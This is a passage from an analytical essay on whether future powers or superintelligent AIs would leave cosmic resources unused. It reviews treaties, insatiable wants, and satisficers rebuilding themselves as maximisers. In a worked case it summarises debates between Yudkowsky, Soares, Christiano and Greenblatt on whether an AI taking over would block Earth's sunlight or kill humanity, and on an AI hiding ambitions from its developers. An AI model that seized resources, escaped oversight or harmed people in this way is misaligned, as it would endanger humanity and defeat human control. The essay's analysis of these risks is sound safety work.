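The arsenals also change the value of one more atom. A singleton whose other wants are fully met may have no use for another asteroid. A power with the same wants and an armed neighbour can turn the asteroid into armour, which gives the neighbour a reason to do the same with the next one. As long as the fear lasts and more weapons still help, λ stays above zero for both. Neither has to keep up with a moving frontier, so they also have time to work the slow, poor deposits that Hanson's colonists skip. A few frightened powers may therefore come closer to allocating every atom than either a singleton or many racing colonists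 would, even though most of what they built would sit idle.

Fear can also keep land empty. Since 1953, a strip about 4 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long, where almost nobody lives, has separated North and South Korea. If two powers split the galaxy down the middle and kept an empty zone 100 light years wide between them, the zone would take up only about 0.13% of the disc but contain more than a hundred million stars. Under the stricter test, those stars are allocated as long as the gap makes the powers safer. If the powers came to trust each other, the stars would be spare, and either power might want to move in.

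Rich powers may have little desire for war. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's observation that prosperity increases what a winner could take but makes each side more satisfied with what it has. A power that owns half a galaxy and values resources logarithmically would refuse a war with a 90% chance of winning the other half if losing would leave it with a thousandth of what it has. A power that valued every star equally would fight at far worse odds. Assadi notes that steeply diminishing returns from wealth are a feature of present human psychology, which future agents may not share.

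### Treaties against racing

War and arms races use up resources that the parties could have divided, so in principle there is always a bargain that both would prefer. Following the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi describes two obstacles that can keep rational powers from reaching one. They may know different things about their own strength and be unable to prove what they know without giving away military secrets. They may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and so give it 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources make the first country stronger, and nothing stops it from then demanding more.

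Users can sometimes police a commons without any government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one each day. The fishers monitored and enforced these rules themselves.

In the fish war, whether such a pact holds depends on how quickly cheating is detected. When two users share a fuel store and b is 0.95, each takes 2.5% of the store a year under a pact, while a cheat would do best to take about 4.9%. If the other user discovers the cheating and abandons the pact for good, both end up taking about 4.8%. The cheat then comes out ahead only if the cheating goes unnoticed for at least about 18 years. More patient users can tolerate far slower detection. At a discount rate of one part in ten billion a year, cheating would have to stay hidden for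 more than nine billion years to leave the cheat better off, so the 100,000 years that light needs to cross the galaxy would be a minor delay.

That is encouraging, but it assumes the victim can still retaliate. A cheat who spends the extra fuel on a surprise attack may never be punished. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) also found that threats can improve the outcome of the fish war, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation is possible.

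Pacts are even more fragile if the remaining members keep cooperating after one leaves, as Walker and colleagues assume. Once they count the fish a deserter catches while the stock is collapsing, only pacts between two users survive, and only in a small range of cases. Their model seems to support pacts of any size when that catch is left out, because in some cases a single deserter would destroy the whole stock and be left with nothing.

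Verification is the hardest part to judge. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. A ban on racing for the stars might be more like the biological weapons ban, because an owner of a star could easily hide the energy needed to launch a one-tonne probe at 0.99 of light speed. Anyone 1,000 light years away who spotted the launch would have only ten years' warning. A limit on the total spent on racing would be easier to check than a ban on launches, because it is hard to burn a large part of a star unnoticed.

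Better technology could help both inspectors and cheats. Assadi discusses cryptographic proofs that reveal only what a negotiation needs, payments that a party forfeits if it breaks its word, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. But rivals who build a machine together may try to sabotage it. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write inspection software that looked sound but would pass fake warheads as real ones, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about each other's intentions from the code than we would learn about a person's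 from a brain scan.

An effective arms treaty would remove much of the pressure to use every asteroid for defence, and a singleton would have no rival to create that pressure. Whether the asteroids were used would still depend on how much their owners wanted. A single owner with unlimited wants would take everything worth taking, though with less hurry and waste than Hanson's colonists. An owner that wanted less could stop sooner, and nobody could punish it for stopping.

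## Whether the owners' wants ever run out

An owner with no rivals stops wanting more resources only when λ, the value of one more unit, reaches zero. Whether λ ever reaches zero depends on the owner's wants. A want is satiable if the owner can meet it so fully that more resources would not help. For example, a diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people with plenty of air rarely stockpile more.

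Someone with a satiable want for oxygen and an insatiable want to improve the world has insatiable wants overall. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) uses this example to argue about superintelligent AI. The same reasoning applies to any owner that adds its wants together, if at least one of them is insatiable.

### One unmet want

Suppose an owner has one open-ended want and can meet all the others with a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear power station. The others then use about 3 parts in 10¹⁸ of the Sun's output, and the open-ended want uses the rest.

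Even a very weak open-ended want can take almost all the energy. Suppose that spending x gigawatts on the ordinary wants is worth 1 − e^(−x) to the owner, which approaches 1 as x grows, and that spending the Sun's whole output on the open-ended want would add only 0.01. The best plan gives the ordinary wants 45 gigawatts, or about one part in 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output, and the rest to the open-ended one. With this much energy to divide, the split depends far more on how quickly each want levels off than on how much the owner cares about it.

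*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion about very rich people. Forethought expects that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever wants level off most slowly. These wants need not be noble, and could include collecting galaxies or having more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two other reasons an owner could always want more. It might be unsure whether it has met its goal, so an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep using energy to become more certain that it was. It might also want to defend what it has achieved, so the same AI could build fortifications to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue, including aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

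Doubt seems the weaker of the two reasons to keep wanting more resources. If each new sensor halves the chance of a mistake, a thousand sensors reduce it to less than one in 10³⁰¹. Long before the thousandth, the most likely mistake would be one that no sensor could catch, such as a flaw in the AI's idea of "red", so another sensor might add nothing. Defence is harder to dismiss, because even an owner with modest wants has something to lose. But it mainly gives the owner a reason to claim resources and hold them in reserve, so most of those resources could go unused for a very long time.

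Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is open-ended, meaning it can't be fully met. If a mind has 100 wants, each with an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 99.4%. The chances may not be independent, though, since whatever limited one want might also have limited the others.

The argument also depends on the satisfaction from each want adding up. An owner might instead be only as satisfied as its least satisfied want. Once its satiable wants are at their maximum, satisfying the open-ended one beyond that level adds nothing, so the owner can be completely satisfied even though one of its wants never can be.

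### Settling for good enough

An owner might not try to get the most it can. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. It seems that a satisficing owner would leave most of the universe alone.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the three researchers behind the aestivation hypothesis, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that it might not. His satisficer is content with anything that brings its expected utility up to some threshold. If it values each paperclip equally and its threshold is nine, it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But it could also build a maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, or turn itself into one. Unless others penalise maximisers,

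E(U, given a maximiser of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U)

because the satisficer will sometimes choose an action that is merely good enough. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold, it could also get there by building a maximiser and leaving the work to it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Can we just make it lazy?*, compare this to a lazy person who finds an easy way to create a hard-working servant.

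The inequality shows that building a maximiser would be good enough for a satisficer, but it doesn't show that the satisficer would prefer building one to making ten paperclips and stopping. The agent is indifferent between the two, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition doesn't specify. Theorem 1 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares had the same limitation, since it showed only that an indifferent agent might interfere with a region.

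A commenter on Armstrong's post found a case where the satisficer does have to change. Sally, whose threshold is nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would turn down the nine and get ten, which raises the expected total to nine, so she rewrites herself as one. But she could reach the same total without rewriting herself if she could decide before the toss to refuse the nine and then stick to that decision.

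The argument also depends on whether "enough" applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. An agent that puts no value on any paperclip after the ninth would find the gamble almost worthless. This agent is a maximiser with a limited want, and it might count its nine paperclips for ever. A third kind of agent could treat having too many paperclips as a failure, which would give it a reason not to build a maximiser. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes research on agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target.

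Over a long enough period, mere indifference isn't much protection. If a satisficer has a one-in-a-million chance each year of building a maximiser it can't control, the chance that it has never done so after ten million years is about 1 in 22,000. The change would also be hard to reverse, because a maximiser has little reason to turn itself into a satisficer. An owner that stays content for that long probably needs an active wish not to create anything greedier than itself.

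In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their arguments about lazy servants and unmet wants simplify a deeper one. They think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing it only a little and making sure nothing else pushes it harder. They base this on a recurring lesson from research on the problem. If they are right, easily satisfied AIs will be hard to build and may not stay easily satisfied. The argument applies less to a singleton run by people, because people already have many wants that level off.

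### When more isn't worth the risk

Some wants have a ceiling that the owner can approach but never reach. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill discuss an example in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to value wealth in this way:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, and α determines how quickly the value of that wealth levels off. With α at 0.01, the agent would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of owning the universe.

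More wealth is always worth something to this agent, so it would take the whole universe if it could do so without risk or effort. It would also use energy to collect more energy, as long as it gained more than it used. But risk could deter it, because it could lose what it already has, which it values almost as much as the whole universe.

If it can try to take everything, with a probability p of ending up with nothing, it should do so only if p is less than e^(−αw). With α at 0.01, this gives:

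| Present wealth | Highest risk worth taking to gain everything |
|---|---|
| $100 | 37% |
| $394 | 2% |
| $1,000 | 0.0045% |
| $10,000 | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

No real plan to settle a galaxy could be as safe as the last row requires. If staying at home were perfectly safe, an agent with $10,000 would leave the rest of the universe alone.

But staying at home also carries some probability q of losing everything, and a wealthy agent of this kind should expand whenever p is lower than q. It might then settle a whole galaxy for safety, even though the extra stars were otherwise worth almost nothing to it. A limit on its wants therefore weakens the case for expanding to gain resources, but not the case for expanding as a defence.

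Thornley and MacAskill think the agent would keep these preferences after reflecting on them. An unlimited maximiser would accept gambles that this agent considers terrible, so the agent has good reason not to build one.

An owner with ambitious wants can also hold back to avoid losing what satisfies its other wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI with 90% of its motives satisfiable with few resources and 10% ambitious and unwanted by its developers. Once the developers have satisfied the 90%, the ambitious 10% determines almost everything else the AI does. But the AI could lose what satisfies the 90%, so it would be much more afraid of being caught than a purely ambitious AI would be.

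### Does value level off?

Most people say they would be content with a finite amount of money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much they would need for their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an account by one of the researchers. Fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion, and most chose $10 million or less. Economists who disagreed cited work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues as evidence that wants are insatiable.

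The question was about people's own lives, and someone who needs only $10 million for their own life may still want to change the world. Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would use a friendly genie to wipe out malaria. That ambition is large but finite, so saying yes wouldn't show that someone's wants are unlimited.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the ethical question of whether the value of the best future a civilisation could create rises in proportion to its resources. On a linear view it does. Each galaxy put to the best use adds as much value as the one before, so λ never falls for an owner who holds this view. With about 20 billion galaxies in reach, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

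Linear views can seem fanatical because they rank a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed solar system of a hundred billion free and happy people. This is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with a limit behave much like linear ones. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For example, if value levels off on a scale a million times larger than everything we could reach, the last galaxy we settle adds 99.9999% as much value as the first.

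Value levels off within our reach only if the limit is low and applies just to the difference our own civilisation makes. Even then, much depends on how the view counts bad things. Suppose it adds up good and bad separately, and one solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the limit on either. A civilisation with 10²² stars would then lose more than half of the achievable value if things went badly around one star, even if they went wonderfully around all the others.

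An owner with that view would have all the good it could use, but might still search every star for any remaining trace of bad. Or it might settle only a few stars, since each extra one would add almost no good and would create another chance for something to go wrong. If it couldn't be sure of keeping a galaxy free of suffering, it might do best to leave the galaxy empty.

If a view puts an upper limit on value, value levels off more easily when the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this approach implausible. It implies that if good and bad exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

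Their argument is about which moral views are plausible, but the eventual owners may not hold a plausible one. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that very few people today have linear, cosmic-scale values, but suggests two reasons why more people might in future. First, people may adopt such values after reflecting with the help of superintelligent advisers. Second, once people are very rich, they may turn to whichever of their wants have the most slowly diminishing returns. The second reason requires only that people already have a few wants of this kind.

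### Impatience, rules and wilderness

An owner with unlimited wants may still leave distant resources alone if it is impatient. Every year, a star like the Sun gives off some 20 trillion times the energy needed to launch a one-tonne probe at 0.99 of light speed. That is an excellent return, but it comes late. Suppose the owner values energy used at the new star as much as energy used at home, apart from the delay. Counting only the launch energy, these are the furthest stars worth settling:

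| Discount rate per year | Furthest star worth settling |
|---|---|
| 3% | About 1,150 light years |
| 1% | About 3,500 light years |
| 0.1% | About 37,000 light years |

Even the most patient of these owners would never send a probe to another large galaxy. But impatience is a reason to use nearby resources sooner, and it leaves distant ones unused only if nobody more patient wants them. Forethought points out that impatient groups could trade with patient ones, taking goods now in exchange for resources that will be useful later. Patient people also save more, so their share of wealth should grow if property rights last long enough.

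Besides pursuing goals, owners may follow rules about what they are allowed to do. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a moral view can rank every outcome without always requiring people to bring about the best one. Someone might agree that a planet would produce more happiness as a computer and still refuse to dismantle it because they had promised not to. In the balance conditions, such a rule removes the planet from R, the total the owner has to divide. The planet is then safe however high λ rises, whereas an owner who merely wanted to keep it might use it once λ was high enough.

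The owner may look for ways round the rule. One of Armstrong's critics compared his satisficer to a man who wants as much money as possible and is honest only because of a law he can switch off whenever he likes. A rule the owner cares about should last longer. But most rules would protect only particular things, such as inhabited planets or old treaties, so they wouldn't lead an owner to leave most lifeless stars alone.

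A wish for wilderness could lead owners to leave resources unused. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as an eternal nature preserve. On other views, this would waste nearly everything.

A want for wilderness can be open-ended too. Suppose an owner wants as much untouched nature as possible and can meet all its other wants with a gigawatt. It would collect about 3 parts in 10¹⁸ of the Sun's output and let the rest shine into space. Although almost none of the sunlight would be active, none would be spare, because collecting any more would make things worse by the owner's standards.

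### Small wants in a large budget

The same distinction applies to a wild planet that its owner is only mildly fond of. The planet is allocated, because the owner's plans would go slightly worse without it. If the owner didn't care about the planet at all, it would be spare, and the owner wouldn't object to somebody else dismantling it. Unlimited wants are therefore compatible with any number of parks, museums and kept promises, as long as somebody wants each one more than whatever would replace it.

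A mature civilisation could satisfy many such wants using a very small share of its resources. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated the computation needed to simulate the entire mental history of humanity. Assuming 100 billion people who each live 50 years, with brains that perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, he put the total at roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so he concluded that it could run the simulation with less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

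Multiplying Bostrom's figures gives about 15 times as many operations as he reported, or up to 1.5 × 10³⁷. The planet-sized computer would then need up to 15 millionths of a second at full power. Bostrom allowed for errors of several orders of magnitude, so the discrepancy makes little difference to his argument. Even if the computer simulated all of human history every day, it would use less than one part in five billion of its time.

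For almost no civilisation to run ancestor simulations, Bostrom argued, practically every rich individual would have to lack the desire, or laws would have to stop the few who had it. Leaving most of a civilisation's resources unused would require similar agreement or enforcement. If a few members were still unsatisfied, the satisfied majority would lose nothing by letting them have the remaining stars, so those stars would stay unused only if somebody wanted them left alone.

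Owners whose wants level off early could get almost everything they want, even if other owners' wants are unlimited. Forethought imagines a majority that is content with a free and happy society in the Milky Way, and a minority that wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority kept the Milky Way and let the minority have every other reachable galaxy, each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

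Such a bargain is possible only if someone has a want that takes few resources to satisfy, and the power to insist on it. Exactly what they want also affects how much is left unused. An owner curious only about human history could run Bostrom's simulation and dismantle the Earth, but one that wanted the Earth to go on supporting life would have to leave its material in place and keep the planet supplied with sunlight.

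## A worked case: leaving sunlight for Earth

If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with collectors, would it leave a gap to let sunlight reach Earth? People have argued over this exemption more than any other. We can estimate how much energy the gap would lose, then ask what would make the superintelligence accept that loss. Much of the argument assumes that it is indifferent to humans.

### The price of the light

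By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is our distance from the Sun, d. The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of that sphere, so its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compared asking for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at $170 billion, for $77. By giving up that light permanently, the owner of the solar collectors would lose as much energy as by switching them all off for one second every 70 years.

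A simple gap would let out far more light than that. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches us from all over its disc. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. Nearly all the light passing through it would miss the Earth, so the owner would lose about 30,000 times as much light as we received. To get the price back down to about $77, the owner could catch the stray light with more collectors close to the Earth, or collect everything and beam our share back.

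The collectors would also give off waste heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power from them in infrared as it now receives from the Sun. Added to the usual sunlight, this would warm the planet by 50°C or more, so the owner would have to aim the heat elsewhere or shade us from it. If the collectors left no gap for sunlight, the infrared might keep the oceans from freezing, but plants couldn't grow using it.

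Keeping people alive takes much less energy than keeping the planet lit. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Growing their food with light might take a hundred times as much, which is about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

A growing industry might have to slow down to spare us, and its owner could lose far more by slowing down than by leaving us the sunlight. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 0.7°C. If industry on Earth doubled its power use every year, starting from today's level, its waste heat would warm the surface by about 7°C in less than ten years. To avoid this, the owner would have to move industry into space sooner or expand more slowly. By Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

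| What the owner gives up | Share | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | A thirtieth of a cent |
| All the Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | $77 |
| A simple gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output | $2.3 million |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies | $3 |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies | $34 |

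A month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or perhaps 25 billion stars, while the Earth's sunlight is less than a billionth of the output of one star. For an owner who plans to settle every galaxy within reach, nearly all the loss from sparing the Earth therefore comes from the delay. The delay has the smaller dollar figure because the two figures are based on shares of different totals.

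### Why abundance isn't a reason

Yudkowsky was answering a claim he said was common among enthusiasts for rapid AI development, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He replied that however big the solar system is, an owner who leaves a gap has slightly less for everything else it wants. It gains nothing in return unless it values something that lives on Earth and needs sunlight. The indifference theorems lead to the same conclusion.

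He argued that being willing to give up resources matters much more than having plenty of them. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but so could someone with far less money. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep us alive wouldn't need a big solar system, since the 800 gigawatts required is a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. We also couldn't rely on random generosity. If Arnault gave $77 to one arbitrary cause after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion causes, and there are many more possible causes than that.

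Some readers pointed out that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one count, or 0.06% of his fortune. Yudkowsky's essay allows for this, since it claims only that Arnault won't give up even a small sum for a goal he doesn't have. The comparison therefore counts against the argument from abundance, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to care about people.

The argument also assumes that some AI will want all the light, instead of collecting a few gigawatts and stopping. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is a selection effect. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. One AI with insatiable wants would be enough to take all the light, unless the contented ones stopped it. The assumption is weaker if the first superintelligence to take control is content with little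 and prevents anyone from building a successor.

### Buying the light

Could people pay for their sunlight? Those who think so often cite comparative advantage, the principle, usually credited to the economist David Ricardo, that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries:

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
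|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Making them without trade takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain if they trade at two buns per hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, so each country has what it wanted, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

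The principle compares trading with leaving each other alone, and assumes that both countries continue to exist. Suppose Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and save two hours by owning it. Freedonia would then gain more by seizing the land than by trading, unless seizing it took more than an hour's work. A horse, similarly, can do useful work that is worth less than the hay it eats. Sylvania is safe only if Freedonia gains more from its trade than from its land, after subtracting the work of taking the land.

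People could pay for the Earth's sunlight only by using it to make goods that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. All the human brains on Earth run on about 160 gigawatts, roughly a millionth of the sunlight the planet intercepts, so the superintelligence could run a vast number of its own computers on the rest.

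Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI, objected in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that this doesn't show trade would fail. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but would probably lose more than it gained. An AI that attacked people would face their resistance, break rules that also protect others, and give other AIs a reason to distrust it. It would gain very little, since it could get almost perfect substitutes for our atoms elsewhere, so even small drawbacks might deter it.

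Other participants replied that an AI with advanced enough nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone could respond, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Barnett expected earlier waves of technology to have improved our defences by then.

Barnett is right that the hot dog example can't settle the question. But besides atoms, an AI that took the Earth's sunlight would gain about 8,500 times as much power as humanity uses now, for as long as the Sun lasted. By refusing to slow down for us, it could also gain part of a galaxy. The threat of punishment might outweigh these gains if several powers enforced rules against one another. Nobody could punish a singleton, so the objection is much weaker in that case.

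### Taking the biosphere as well

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considered whether an indifferent AI might mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. He answered, as he and Benson-Tilsen had in their paper, that it can take both. Collectors around the Sun would be enough to kill us by blocking our sunlight, and the AI could also burn the biosphere.

Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Resilience's *The Earth's Battery Is Running Low* reports that living things held about 35 zettajoules (3.5 × 10²² joules) of chemical energy in Roman times. Humans have since destroyed almost half of that biomass, according to the University of Georgia's *Continued destruction of Earth's plant life places humankind in jeopardy*, which leaves about 19 zettajoules. Spread over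 the land, that equals about four days' sunlight, measured above the atmosphere, so Soares's figure was the right order of magnitude.

Nineteen zettajoules is as much energy as humanity uses in 30 years, but the Sun gives off that much in 50 millionths of a second. So the biosphere would be a valuable fuel only for an AI that had not yet built much in space. Soares suggested that the extra energy could speed up the AI's expansion and bring a few more galaxies within reach. If the energy saved 30 hours, the gain would be about a hundredth of a galaxy, or perhaps a billion stars. This is a tiny fraction of the total, but an owner who valued every star equally would still want it.

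Soares also gave a reason unrelated to fuel. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and an AI might find it easier to kill them than to watch them. Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent guards for each person needn't use much more energy than the person's body does. If he is right, even an indifferent AI could keep us from building a rival using very little energy, though it would still have no reason to give us any light.

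### A trillionth of its resources

The disagreements so far concern the zero-spare claim, and are about whether an indifferent owner would want all the light and what it would lose by taking it. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, shifted the dispute to the AI's values in a reply to Soares. He guessed that killing us would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that sparing us would delay it by about a month. Even a tiny preference for or against our survival would then matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought most societies would spend far more than that on many minor goals.

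A billionth of the Sun's output would cover all the sunlight Earth receives twice over. A trillionth would cover only about one part in 450 of it, though this would be enough to grow everyone's food in shelters.

Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He considered conflict between AIs the most likely cause. A few days' head start would add little to what AIs could eventually reach as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share. He also worried about weak AIs that used mass killing to win power, and about AIs that wanted something incompatible with our survival. He thought we were less likely to be killed by an indifferent AI that simply wanted the resources. He also thought industry was more likely to ruin the Earth's climate than collectors were to block its sunlight.

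Shulman agreed with Christiano "approximately in full". He added that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. Telling them they will almost certainly die would therefore mislead them if it isn't true.

Soares answered that his essay was only about AIs that don't care at all, and that he had thought little about the alternatives. He expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he didn't expect long fights over resources. He also thought that an AI that cared about something like humans might build improved copies and discard the originals, which he would count as killing us.

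*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* collects the two men's further argument about whether AIs would care. Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving weak creatures that already exist some of what they want. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, and he estimated that they spend more than a millionth of their resources this way. To be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth, we would have to expect them to be a million times less kind than we are.

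Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human evolution that helped to make us kind, as evidence that other minds wouldn't be. Christiano thought the length of the list was evidence against this, since it suggested that many different things can produce kindness. AIs also learn by imitating people, in settings where people expect them to be kind. But he found one opposing argument persuasive, which is that evolution had little time to act on humans after they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as its abilities grow. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, the AI would eventually lose it.

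Soares doubted that even humans are kind in this sense. He might spend $5 to give every fish what it wanted, but he would rather spend it helping the fish become creatures that understood friendship. He thought an AI might similarly decide to improve us in ways we would hate. Christiano replied that most people who set out to help someone would notice if the person didn't want to be murdered, and would try something else. Soares then thought it slightly more likely that an AI would warp existing people instead of killing them.

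Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, raised a different problem. He expected "kindness" to break down as a concept once a very powerful mind had thought it through. Such a mind might see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could create. Habryka thought he might come to the same view after enough reflection.

We have little evidence to settle this. Christiano's evidence comes from a single species, and Soares relies on a judgement about how many ways of caring would leave us alive. Yudkowsky and Soares still think a smarter-than-human AI would most likely consume the Earth for its resources (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, If Anyone Builds It).

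### When slight concern isn't enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tried to quantify the possibilities. He agreed that if AIs had all the power and no motive to keep us alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thought that by preserving the Earth, AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, and that most of this loss would come from the delay.

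Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little about people, or expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for sparing humanity. He gave a slight motive a 20% chance of failing, so the chance that the AIs have one and it is enough is about 70%. After allowing for the chance of a much stronger motive, he estimated that industrial growth had a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

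Greenblatt then added the deaths that AIs might cause while seizing power or because they wanted people dead. If AIs took over against their developers' intentions, he thought there was about a 25% chance of human extinction and expected about half of all people to die. He described his notes as low-effort and speculative, so his reasons are more useful than his percentages.

He described three ways a slight motive could fail, one of which is impatience. If use of the resources is delayed by a month, a perfectly patient owner loses about one part in 60 billion of the total value. An owner that discounts the future at 3% a year loses about one part in 400, which is 150 million times as much. For the loss to be less than a billionth, the discount rate would have to be below about one part in 80 million a year. Greenblatt noted, though, that impatient AIs would also have less reason to seize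 power and more reason to make deals with us.

Rival AIs might also be unable to stop an industrial race. Suppose two of them have equal industries that double every month. If both pause for a month, their shares stay equal and they lose almost nothing. If only one pauses, its share of the total falls from half to a third. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for us wouldn't accept that loss, so we would need both to agree to pause.

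An AI might also never act on such a small wish. Greenblatt observed that people and organisations are bad at pursuing small priorities that take little effort but have little to do with their main work. He thought this kind of neglect was possible but unlikely in AIs. A superintelligence could work out how to spare the Earth using very little energy compared with the sunlight involved, so it would have less reason than a busy organisation to neglect the wish.

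An AI that cares enough to keep people alive might still not leave sunlight for Earth unless it also cares where and how they live. It could let the oceans boil and keep us in shelters, or it could scan our brains and run the copies on a computer, which Greenblatt thought might take only about a trillionth of its resources. He counted scanning people against their will as death. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even slight concern for humanity could lead AIs to give us a good life using a tiny fraction of their resources, but it doesn't assume that this life would be on a sunlit Earth.

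### Small preferences and small shares

Someone who cares slightly about something may still spend none of their resources on it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If the two cost the same and the shopper doesn't get tired of peaches, the shopper will buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of the budget on apples.

The result depends on how the owner combines its wants. Suppose it spends x on its own projects and y on humans, and tries to maximise

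(1 − w) ln x + w ln y

It then gives humans exactly the share w of whatever it has. If w is a billionth, they get a billionth. But suppose it maximises

G + v × (1 if it spares the Earth, otherwise 0)

where G is the number of galaxies it settles and v is what the Earth is worth to it, measured in galaxies. If sparing the Earth means a month's delay, the owner does so only if v is more than about a quarter. It could value the Earth as much as a billion other stars and still refuse.

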